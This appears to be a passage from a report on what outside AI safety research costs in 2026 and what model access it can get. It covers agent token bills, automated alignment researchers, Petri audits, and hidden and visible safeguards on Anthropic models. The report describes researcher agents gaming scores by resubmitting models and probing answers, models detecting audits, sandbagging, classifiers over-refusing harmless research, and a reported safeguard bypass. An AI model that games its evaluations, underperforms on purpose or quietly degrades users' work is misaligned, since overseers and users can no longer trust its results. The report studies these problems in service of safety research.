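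Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found the same split in data from 2020 to March 2026. List prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. The flagship result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Du defines a flagship as any model costing more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the group, so the flagship trend excludes that price cut. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5.5 counts as a flagship under this definition.

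### Paying for a finished task

What a group actually pays depends on how many tokens of each kind an agent uses:

cost = R × (cache-read price) + W × (cache-write price) + O × (output price)

R is the text the agent rereads from the cache, W is the new text it reads and stores there, and O is the text it writes.

When an agent rereads the whole conversation at each new step, a job with twice as many steps needs about four times as much rereading. If each step adds *a* tokens, the agent has reread *a* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 tokens after *n* steps. At 4,000 tokens a step, that is 4.9 million tokens after 50 steps and 19.8 million after 100.

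In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' token use by running eight models four times each on 500 software problems. The agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a model does when chatting about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the team examined most closely, cache reads were the largest cost even at their discounted price.

Costs were also hard to predict. The most expensive of the four runs at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The agents were poor at forecasting their own token use and tended to guess too low. Extra spending often didn't improve accuracy, which peaked at a moderate cost. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. A group with little money could probably put a firm cap on each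 run and lose few successes. The models all date from 2025, though, and newer ones may waste less.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. The open-weight model Kimi-K2 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 and solved fewer problems. It was also slow to stop on problems it couldn't solve. It used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while GPT-5 used under half a million more.

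Longer reasoning can cancel out a price cut. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost $3.76 per task, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. It cost more despite much cheaper cache reads because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. At the old cache price, it would have cost $5.16 per task.

The difference grew with the next release. On a later version of the index, whose costs aren't comparable with the earlier ones, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task at maximum effort and Fable 5.1 cost $12.99. Fable 5.2's list prices were all 20% lower, so it must have used about two and a half times as many tokens.

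More capable models don't always cost more to use. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on a test of office work while costing 20% less per task.

Users can also avoid much of the increase by choosing a lower effort setting. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at maximum effort. At high effort, the default for customers' programs, it scored 62 for $9.08, about a third of the cost of maximum effort. The next setting up, xhigh, also scored 62 but cost $14.83.

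Running agents in parallel multiplies the bill again. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. CloudZero prices an example agent run at $20.13 on Fable 5.1 and $16.10 on Fable 5.2. If a group went from running ten such agents on Fable 5.1 to a thousand on Fable 5.2, its bill would rise from about $200 to $16,100, despite the price cut. The group could run fewer agents, but it would then explore fewer ideas or wait longer for results.

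### One workload on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Suppose an agent works through an alignment experiment in 100 steps. Each step adds 4,000 tokens to the conversation: 3,000 of files and test results, and 1,000 that the model writes. Over the whole run, the agent rereads 19.8 million tokens from the cache, stores 400,000 there and writes 100,000. Storing tokens in the cache costs $12.50 per million on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and $10 on Fable 5.2.

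| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 19.8 million | $19.80 | $4.95 | $3.96 |
| Cache writes | 0.4 million | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | | $29.80 | $14.95 | $11.96 |

Moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 halves the bill at the same base price, mostly because the job is long. In CloudZero's shorter example run, with 2 million tokens of cache reads and 300,000 of output, the same move saves only 7%, reducing the bill from $21.63 to $20.13.

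The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. To relax that, let g be how many times larger the bill would be at the old prices because the new model uses more tokens, and let r be the share of that larger bill that goes on cache reads. After a 75% cut in the cache-read price:

new bill / old bill = g × (1 − 0.75r)

In the table r is 0.66, so Fable 5.1 could use almost twice as many tokens of every kind before the saving disappeared. Artificial Analysis's figures for its own tasks imply that r was about 0.36 and g about 1.64. These give a ratio of 1.2, which matches the 20% rise it reported. A group can therefore use its own usage records to estimate how much a price cut would save, as long as it also tests how many tokens the new model uses.

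Research agents can easily lose the cache discount. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and an agent that waits longer than that for a training run to finish has to store the whole conversation again. For a 200,000-token conversation on Fable 5.2, this costs $2.00, while rereading it from the cache costs $0.04. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, which costs 1.6 times as much to write to and would be worth it for most experiments that involve waiting.

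The choice of lab can affect cost more than a price cut does. The workload in the table would have cost about $43 on GPT-6 Astra at September prices. OpenAI charged $1 per million tokens for cache reads, and *GPT-6 Astra* lists double rates for input and cache on prompts above 272,000 tokens. The agent passes that length about two-thirds of the way through the workload. Astra might need fewer tokens for the same work, so a group would have to try both models to find out which costs less.

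### Whether the best tools are becoming unaffordable

Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the best AI tools will become unaffordable to many people. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-holders were larger or reasoned for longer. They warn that if this continues, only people and organisations with large budgets may have access to the best models.

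The price cuts of August to November 2026 are evidence against Paleka's prediction when it comes to buying tokens from a top model. Fable became cheaper per token, and a group could run it at low effort for $3.10 a task and get better results than Fable 5.1 gave at any setting. A doctoral student could afford Anthropic's $100-a-month subscription, which CloudZero notes includes Fable for up to half of the weekly usage limit.

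Paleka's argument holds up better for people who want the model's best performance. With $3,000, an outside researcher could run about 970 of Artificial Analysis's tasks on Fable 5.2 at low effort, 330 at the default setting or 113 at maximum effort. The same money would have covered about 230 maximum-effort tasks on Fable 5.1. A lab with a 70% compute margin could run a maximum-effort task on Fable 5.2 for about $8, which is less than an outside group pays for one at the default setting.

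*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The average price that American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68, and frontier models' share of their usage dropped from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall in price partly to labs cutting prices and partly to customers switching to simpler models. The 41% therefore overstates how much cheaper any given model became. The switch also doesn't show that businesses couldn't afford the top models. Kharazian thinks they are still willing to pay high prices but have found that mid-tier models are also very good.

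Four months of cuts is also a short period to judge from, and some of the prices are temporary. PYMNTS reports that Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a mid-tier model, will double on 1 January.

Outside groups that evaluate new models are the most exposed to rising costs. A group that uses a model to write code can switch to a cheaper model, but an evaluator has to test the one a lab has just released. It also has to test that model at high effort, since a dangerous ability might not appear at a lower setting. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens in its maximum-effort run of the Intelligence Index, which would cost $11,000 at list price, excluding input.

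## What a small budget can now buy: automated alignment researchers at about $4 an hour

Testing safety fixes on small open-weight models costs far less than evaluating a lab's newest model. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues put the API inference cost of an automated researcher running on Claude Opus 4.8 at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The automated researchers reduced ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small models, and their best methods scored higher than ideas from experienced safety researchers.

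This is probably the best evidence so far that an outside group with a modest grant can do useful automated safety research. But it covers only problems that can be scored reliably and automatically, and inference is a small part of such a project's cost.

### How the agents worked

Each run focused on one behaviour, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), deception, hallucination, or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each behaviour, the team chose one of five open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, picking one with plenty of room to improve. For deception, it chose Gemma-2-2B, which answers a factual question correctly in neutral conditions but contradicts itself when a user pressures it.

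A run began with four agents that surveyed earlier research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each one repeated the same cycle:

1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, and picked a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method, before it had any results.
3. A monitor checked its code.
4. It trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.
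5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum that all five agents could read.

The team banned training on text from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method. Most methods used the target model's own output. On deception, for instance, the best method collected the answers Gemma gave without pressure and trained the model to give the same answers under pressure.

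The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. On one hallucination benchmark it was 0.577, so a method that raised the score to 0.80 would close 53% of the gap. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third gets zero.

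Agents that optimise a score tend to look for shortcuts. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 rejected any method that used benchmark data or a larger model's output, and another rejected code that didn't match the agent's description of it. The team also held out one benchmark per behaviour, stored where the agents couldn't read it. Afterwards, monitors checked the logs of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitors may have missed some cheating, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning.

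### What the methods achieved

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The team applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The same methods beat the untrained models in almost all the Petri audits. The audits are the cleanest test because the team had used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods.

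Scoring agents on several benchmarks was essential. When the team used a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model is processing), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap. It closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, meaning the model got worse there. A group that used one benchmark to save money could easily end up with a method that doesn't work on others.

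Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too generous. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in the Anthropic research blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The team's check caught only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, because the test had just 200 prompts. Using 800 would have halved the margin of error.

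### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each, and Chen's team implemented and tested them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. If that is elapsed time rather than the agents' combined hours, five agents would have used $128 of inference, the price of 51 minutes of a human researcher's time.

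Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. That is a serious handicap under the scoring rule, which gives zero to a method that fails to improve one benchmark. An agent that gets a zero can change the method and try again. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

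The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would on average be about 13 points too high, while the best of four human ideas would be about 5 points too high. On deception, the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human idea, and luck could explain part of that lead. Anthropic's chart for deception compares the agents' result, 85% of the gap closed, with the average of the human ideas, 20%, rather than the best of them, which makes the lead look much larger.

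A fairer test would give human researchers the same chips and two days to iterate, perhaps with a coding agent to help. Chen and colleagues see their result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

The team also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is encouraging for a group without senior researchers because it suggests agents can come up with methods on their own. The group would still need someone who can tell whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

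### The bill for one behaviour

Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour use $960 of inference. If each agent also keeps one H200 for the whole run, the group needs 240 GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip). With a rental price of *p* dollars an hour, the total is:

cost = $960 + 240 × *p*

The run costs $1,920 at an illustrative chip price of $4 an hour, or $2,880 at $8 an hour. Both totals assume the maximum of 240 GPU-hours. The agents tried about 160 methods per behaviour, which at half an hour each comes to 80 GPU-hours of training, plus some time for scoring.

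Inference is cheap here partly because the agents spend much of their time waiting. Each agent completed one method about every 90 minutes, for about $6, and the chip was training for at least a third of that time. Each cycle also started a fresh session, with the agent's notes in a file, so the agent didn't have to reread a growing conversation. An agent that wrote code without pause could cost much more per hour.

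Prices have fallen since the study. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 4.8 for input and output and 60% less for cache reads. If the newer model used the same number of tokens, the $960 would fall to between $384 and $768.

A group could also stop early, because the agents on average reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, after roughly $240 of inference. The rest of the run may improve the methods even less than it raises their scores. For two behaviours, the team used Petri to audit methods from across the leaderboard, and the mid-ranked ones did about as well as the top-ranked ones. This is weak evidence, because the team tested only four methods per behaviour.

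### What the $4 leaves out

The $4 an hour appears to cover only the researcher agents' inference. The project also paid for the literature survey, the monitors, the models that graded answers on some benchmarks, and the Petri audits.

People also did some of the work, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. With four to six benchmarks per behaviour, they had 200 to 300 items to check. At two minutes per item and $150 an hour, this takes 7 to 10 hours and costs $1,000 to $1,500, which is more than the agents' inference costs.

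Repeat runs are another large cost. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the results changed less than they varied between identical runs. A group comparing two approaches therefore needs several runs of each. The 60 runs that tested human starting points would have cost up to $57,600 in inference if each used five agents for the full 48 hours.

The table estimates what an outside group might spend on one behaviour. The $960 and $150 come from the study's figures, and the other quantities are assumptions.

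| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher agents | Three runs at $960 | $2,880 |
| Survey, monitors, graders and audits | Half as much again | $1,440 |
| Chip rental | Three runs of 240 hours at $4 | $2,880 |
| Checking benchmarks | 8 hours at $150 | $1,200 |
| Running the project and checking results | 80 hours at $150 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $20,400 |

Inference comes to $4,320, or 21% of the total. Halving token prices would save the group about $2,200. A lab with a 70% compute margin would pay about $1,300 for the same inference, making the whole project only 15% cheaper, so a lab's price advantage makes little difference to a project like this. Staff time is the largest expense, and a doctoral student whose salary is already covered could do the work for about $7,200.

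Chips account for most of the cost when the target model is larger. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues tackled ten behaviours at once, first in a 32-billion-parameter model and then in a 72-billion-parameter one. Each run used twelve agents for seven days, and each agent had eight H100s, an older Nvidia chip. That is 16,128 GPU-hours per run, or about $64,500 at $4 per GPU-hour. If the agents still cost $4 an hour, their inference would add about $8,100. Scoring the larger model also took about 124,000 conversations, because the team audited 227 versions of it in 548 conversations each.

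The larger model's average Petri score fell from 6.54 to 4.30, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. Its best version appeared 80 hours before the run ended, so almost half of the chip time brought no further improvement. A group paying for its own compute could stop after a day without progress, but it might miss a late improvement.

Checking whether a model refuses harmless requests is worth paying for even on a tight budget. In the run on the smaller model, the version with the best safety score reached 48, but the team rejected it because it refused too many such requests. The best acceptable version scored 22. Without the check, the team would have reported more than twice the improvement for a much less useful model.

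### The earlier weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment in which nine agents raised the score for weak-to-strong supervision from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents worked on a dataset of chat replies, using a model with half a billion parameters to teach a model with 4 billion to predict which of two replies people prefer.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Ten-behaviour study |
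|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| Agents | Nine, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per behaviour, on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agent-hours | 800 | Up to 240 per behaviour |
| Cost per agent-hour | $22, including training | $4, inference only |
| Total | About $18,000 | Up to $960 per behaviour, plus chips and checks |
| Human comparison | Two researchers tuned four known methods for seven days | 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them |

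The earlier study's $22 an hour includes chips and the later study's $4 doesn't, so the two rates don't show that automated research became five times cheaper in four months. Adding one H200 at $4 an hour brings the later study's rate to $8. A single training job could also take almost two hours in the earlier study, compared with about half an hour in the later one.

The earlier comparison with humans is in some ways fairer because the two researchers could iterate. But they were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had 800 hours to do it.

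How well the methods transferred depended on the task. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new maths tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues suspect that their attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 failed because their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They tested only one idea on it, so the failure doesn't rule out transfer to large models.

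When Wen and colleagues gave each agent its own vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, the agents scored 0.97. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and scored under 0.7, less than three times the human baseline. This seems to conflict with the later finding that human ideas made no difference. Perhaps agents benefit from starting in different directions but don't need a detailed plan. The tasks and models also differed, so a research group should probably test both approaches on its own problem.

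The agents cheated more inventively here. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on completely new datasets, and they expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from proposing ideas to designing evaluations.

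### What an automated audit costs

Petri costs less to start using because an audit involves no training. A researcher gives the auditor a short instruction called a seed. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues instructed the auditor to make a clearly harmful request in a disguise it invented, such as a role-play.

*Running Audits*, Meridian Labs' manual for the tool, says the auditor usually uses the most tokens because it rereads the whole conversation and plans each turn. The manual recommends the strongest available model as judge. The main ways to save money are allowing fewer turns than the default of 30 and compressing the auditor's record of a long conversation. Speed usually depends on the API's rate limits.

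At list prices, one audit would cost roughly $2.45 with Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor, target and judge. This estimate assumes caching and 30 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens to the conversation, half from the auditor and half from the target. The auditor and the target would cost about $1.07 each, and the judge about $0.30. Running all 181 seeds in Petri 2.0 once would cost about $440, and running each five times would cost about $2,200. Long reasoning before each turn would raise these figures.

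Measured token counts are also low. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri used an average of 717,000 tokens a run, compared with 422,000 for a lighter tool called SimpleAudit. Even if every token were billed at Opus 5.5's output price, a Petri run would cost $14.34.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports the cost of a related job, checking the benchmarks themselves. An auditor running on Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $0.60 per task at list prices, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark. Prompt caching kept the cost down. The staff time spent checking benchmarks can cost more than the agents' inference for a single run, and an outside group could use such an auditor to reduce it.

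A cheap audit can mislead, however, because models often detect that they are being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) used extra inference to make Petri's conversations more realistic. At every turn the auditor drafted four possible moves and revised each one twice, using feedback from a copy of the target model. The copy then picked the move that looked most like real use.

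To measure realism, the team showed the target model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time before the change and 26% after it. For Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2% to 7%, so it could still nearly always tell the audit from the real conversation.

This method cost about as much as extending an ordinary audit from 30 turns to 235. At that length, the $440 set of audits would cost about $3,500 if cost rises in proportion to the number of turns. Longer audits at the same cost uncovered more worrying behaviour than this method, but their conversations were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues think longer audits are better for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game tests. Realism matters more to a group that suspects a model behaves well only because it detects that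 it is being tested.

### Repeating the work outside a lab

Chen did this research in Anthropic's fellowship programme, but an outside group could buy, rent or download almost everything the main experiments used. Anthropic uses open-weight models for all its fellows' projects, and the code for both automated-researcher studies is public. An outside group might still run into refusals that the fellows did not, especially when working on jailbreaks.

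One run for each of the ten behaviours would cost up to $9,600 in agent inference and, at $4 an hour, another $9,600 in chips. Monitors and staff would add to that, but a fairly small grant could still cover an independent replication. This would be worth funding because Anthropic sells the model that did the research and has an interest in the result.

People outside the labs already do comparable work on auditing. Eight of the nine researchers on Ahlqvist and colleagues' paper are from outside the labs: they come from the UK AI Security Institute, Meridian Labs and two research programmes. The team tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But to save money, they used only 50 of the 149 seeds they considered suitable in their experiments on larger amounts of inference.

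An outside group couldn't repeat the final experiment in Chen and colleagues' paper, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This shows that the approach can work on a model close to the frontier, which an outside group can't find out from small open-weight models alone. But the scores cover only the ten behaviours in the study, so they don't show that 60 hours of automated work can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

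## Models and permissions that outside groups cannot buy

An outside group with unlimited money couldn't have bought the early version of Opus 4.8 that Chen and colleagues' agent retrained. Labs also withhold the versions of their models that have no safeguards, and they use their newest models for weeks or months before selling them. For almost three weeks in June 2026, no customer could buy Anthropic's best public model because of a US government order.

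These restrictions affect some kinds of safety work much more than others. A group that measures dangerous capabilities may need special permission from the lab to get any meaningful result, while one that retrains small open-weight models may never run into the restrictions.

### Hidden limits on AI development work

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two have the same parameters, but Fable has extra classifiers. Anthropic said these would detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on a model's output to copy its abilities). The weaker Opus 4.8 would answer those requests, and users would see a notice each time.

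Anthropic disclosed a fourth restriction only in the system card, a 319-page safety document. Fable would still answer requests about frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains a large model, but less well and with no notice to the user. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by methods such as changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the next day, reproduces the original passage and gives Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

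That could still be a large share of one group's work. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable as much as the average customer, the limits would apply to 30% of their requests, or about 3% if they used it ten times as much.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that Anthropic set the limits because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from slowing its rivals.

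*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation for the secrecy. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it quickly, with very few false positives. The *Thoughts* post had already asked why, if hidden limits are harder to get around, Anthropic didn't use them against hacking, where misuse seems more dangerous.

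### The objections, and what Anthropic changed

Researchers who build open models were among the policy's angriest critics. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert calling it "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

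Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier development, while everyone else would have access to it (Fortune, 2026). He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This doesn't follow, because a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one. Howard's stronger complaint is that Anthropic was still letting itself do the work it was making harder for others, which would increase its lead.

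Much of safety research, such as interpretability or changing how a model trains so that it behaves better, is close to frontier model development. The *Thoughts* post describes asking many friends in the field whether Fable would limit their research. Almost none could tell, so they were reluctant to use it at all. The limits therefore discouraged use well beyond the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic meant to affect.

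Hidden limits are a particular problem for automated research because, if an agent's training method fails, the group needs to know whether the idea was bad or the agent wrote deliberately weakened code. The group could check by repeating the work with another lab's model, but this would roughly double the inference bill.

Anthropic ended the secrecy late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and revised the system card the next day. Opus 4.8 would now visibly take over flagged requests, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. The limits stayed, and Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests. One researcher reported that Opus 4.8 had taken over while Fable was analysing possible errors in the maths of a published machine-learning paper. A reader of Lambert's newsletter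 said that Fable had flagged a question about a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning.

Visible limits are still much easier to work with. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now simply test whether Fable restricted his work. He wanted unrestricted access, but said the secrecy had damaged his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have.

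Anthropic's consumer terms also cover more than its classifiers do. Read literally, they treat developing or training any machine-learning model as competing with Anthropic, which would include retraining small open-weight models in projects like Chen and colleagues' study. Anthropic seems unlikely to enforce the terms this way against safety researchers, since the code for that study is public.

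### How a blocked request affects an agent

In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers a flagged request automatically. Through the API, Fable's classifiers block the request by default and return a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback to another model. This matters for agents because a long run gives the classifiers many chances to make a mistake. If each step has a probability *q* of triggering a block, and the steps are independent, then over *n* steps:

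probability of at least one block = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A 100-step run has a 3% chance of hitting a block if the block rate is 0.03% a step, and a 63% chance if the rate is 1%. A group working near the boundary of a restricted topic could therefore have most of its long runs stopped, even though the classifiers pass 99% of its requests.

Turning on the fallback keeps the agent running. That is fine if the group only wants the work done, and Opus 4.8, the model used in the ten-behaviour study, is a reasonable substitute. But if the group is measuring what Fable can do, some of its results will come from Opus 4.8 instead. It would have to record every switch and either discard the affected runs or report them separately.

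### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, three days after Fable went on sale.

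The government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed that a narrow bypass justified withdrawing a commercial model, and warned that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the bypass came from researchers at Amazon. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

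The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An outside group whose agents write experiment code all day therefore paid the same price for a slightly less useful model.

During the shutdown, outside groups could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, so most projects could presumably continue in some form, but groups evaluating Fable itself had to stop. The directive didn't bar Anthropic's American employees from using Fable, so the access gap widened suddenly even though prices hadn't changed.

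Nationality restricted access to Mythos for longer. The government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations could use it, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit partners from other countries. At that point, a research group in London or Berlin could not use the model even if it was well funded and met every other condition.

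### What outside researchers said they could not do

The comments on Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* contain the most direct accounts of what the safeguards blocked. The accounts date from around mid-2026, and each describes one person's experience, sometimes after only a few days of using Fable.

The researcher working on AI control had trouble with the cybersecurity safeguards on both Fable and the older Opus 4.8. The Forethought researcher had used Fable for about five days, mostly to review documents and think through strategy. They were sure the work had nothing to do with hacking or AI development, and suspected that the biology classifier caused some of the blocks. Another user was blocked when asking about a Forethought article's claim about how little training the human brain gets.

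A METR employee wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Another commenter reported that Apollo had no version of Fable without the classifiers for AI development.

Nardo had written in the post that safeguards weren't a serious obstacle yet, but might become one of the biggest within six to twelve months. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions in its early data involved no fallback, which gives this view some support. But that figure covers all of Anthropic's customers, few of whom do anything resembling AI control research. The comments show that safeguards were a real obstacle for some researchers, but not how many.

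Anthropic has since narrowed several of the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the Forethought researcher was right about the biology classifier, most of those interruptions have probably stopped.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with cybersecurity safeguards that intervened about 60% less often per session for the average Claude Code user. The model could now search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists tasks that still go to an Opus model, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. Control researchers often need a model to attempt such tasks in a simulated environment, so they may have gained less than the average user.

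It is less clear whether Anthropic has relaxed the limits on frontier model development or left them in place. Its announcement of Fable 5.1 doesn't mention them, and neither does its product page for Mythos 5.2, which describes the newer pair's safeguards in terms of cybersecurity and biology.

### Why some tests need a helpful-only model

If an evaluator tests whether Fable 5 could help someone attack a company's network, the classifiers pass the work to Opus 4.8, so the test measures roughly what Opus 4.8 can do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tasks such as developing exploits. Running the test more times on Fable 5 would only give a more precise estimate of Opus 4.8's ability.

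Safeguards can affect ordinary tests too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Since the two are the same model, the difference of about 5 points presumably comes from tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

Turning off the classifiers solves only part of the problem, because the model itself is also trained to refuse. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A low score on a dangerous task could therefore mean that the model lacked the ability or refused. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing a helpful-only version.

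Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its tests of biological risk. In one test, five teams worked on a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Each team consisted of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a helpful-only version could run influence campaigns. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign targeted simulated people.

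Some audits also need a helpful-only model, because an auditing agent may otherwise refuse to write the harmful request it is supposed to try on the target. A helpful-only version of the target can also help reveal sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test. If it does much better than the normal version on tasks that the normal version appears to attempt seriously, the normal version may be sandbagging.

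Helpful-only versions give imperfect measurements. The Mythos 5 version considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It was also an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic expected to perform similarly to the finished model but did not directly compare with it.

### Who has had models without safeguards

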